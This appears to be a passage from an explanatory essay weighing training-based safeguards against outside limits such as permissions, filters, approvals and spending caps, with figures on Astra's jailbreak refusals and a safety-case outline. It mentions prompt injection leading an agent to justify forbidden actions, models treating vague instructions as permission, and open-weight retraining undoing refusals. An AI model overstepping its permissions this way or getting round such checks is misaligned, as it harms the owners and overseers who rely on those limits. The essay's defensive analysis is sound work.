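| Irreversible actions | One failure may be too many | Fixed limits, required approval, or a delay that allows cancellation | Wrong settings and mistaken approvals |
| False statements | The model may guess when it has no evidence | Checking claims against documents, or running code to test them | Claims that nothing available can check |
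| Systematic misbehaviour | The model has learned a wrong or incomplete rule | Containment until better training or clearer instructions correct the rule | Situations that nobody has tested |
| Weights that others can retrain | A few training steps can undo refusals | Withholding the weights, and limits in systems that belong to someone else | Harm that needs only text |

The case for limits outside the weights is strongest for irreversible actions, because developers can often define these actions precisely and a single failure may cause lasting damage. Bandara and colleagues, who prefer rules inside the agent's reasoning, still require human confirmation for such actions in every workflow.

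The argument for limits outside the weights when an agent reads untrusted text is that an attacker can choose the input. If an agent can't send data outside the company, an attacker can't make it do so, however well they word the message. But useful agents often need to read untrusted text and act on it in the same task. Bandara and colleagues concede that an injected message could lead their agent to justify a forbidden action, and that their framework has no dedicated defence.

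Catastrophic content is harder to limit because the text itself is harmful. No permission system can separate a dangerous explanation from a harmless one, so developers rely on filters and on restricting who can use the model. OpenAI does both for Astra's hacking skills. It gives only a small group of testers access to the most advanced functions at first, and has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

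False statements need outside limits least, because a model can learn to say when it doesn't know. Outside checks are still useful where they exist. Cai and colleagues recommend leaving validation to tools that can run code or retrieve documents, since a model checking its own answer may only repeat the mistake.

For systematic misbehaviour, a limit outside the weights is mostly a temporary measure that contains the model while the developer addresses the cause. If a model treats vague instructions as permission, for example, clearer instructions and better training address the cause.

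Open weights are the exception in the table, because someone with a copy can bypass the developer's filters as well as undo the training. Only limits that others control still apply, such as a bank's cap on transfers or a laboratory's checks on who orders dangerous materials. For harm that depends only on the text, the main decision is whether to release the weights.

### Would better training do more than extra layers?

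Some evidence suggests that developers should put most of their effort into the weights. OpenAI says that its monitoring and automatic stops "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and it wants future models that never trigger them. It put more work into Astra's own refusals, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

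This improvement is more valuable when filters are layered after the model. The share of requests that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%. If later filters missed 5% of those requests in both cases, the combined failure rate would fall from about 2.1% to 0.4%. To get the same result by improving only the filters, OpenAI would have had to cut their miss rate from 5% to about 1%.

Chittepu and colleagues reached a similar result in a direct comparison. Best-of-n with a calibrated penalty for harm was the best of their inference-time methods under their main evaluation, but Safe RLHF, which trains the model with separate scores for reward and harm, achieved the best balance overall. Their models were small, and the judgments of a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, hardly differed between penalties. Still, these results don't lend much support to the claim that methods outside the weights are generally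 stronger.

One argument for hard limits is that they do a different job from training. Better training makes failures rarer, but even a tenfold reduction in the failure rate leaves the largest possible loss unchanged, while a cap on payments limits that loss. Improvements from training are also hard to confirm when failures are very rare, whereas an engineer can often inspect a permission directly. And the next model may lose those improvements, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

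The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this reply. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the attack was possible because the safeguards around the model were different. But this is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case.

It seems fairly clear that a developer needs both, and the harder decision is how much of each is enough for a particular use. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers answer this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. For an agent that makes payments, it might set out the following:

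- what the agent is for, and the largest loss its owner could accept
- how often the model fails, including under attack
- how often the filters miss the cases where the model fails
- evidence that the spending limits work as intended
- which changes, such as a new model or a new tool, would require fresh evidence

This requires the developer to show that the safeguards work together, not just list them, because each could perform well in its own test while all of them fail on the same input.

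*Path to Astra* has some elements of such an argument. It identifies two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and describes protections against each. It concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for release. But OpenAI gives only the model's refusal rate, not how often the classifiers miss the 8.5% of requests that the model fails to refuse, so readers can't work out how often a harmful request would get through the whole system.
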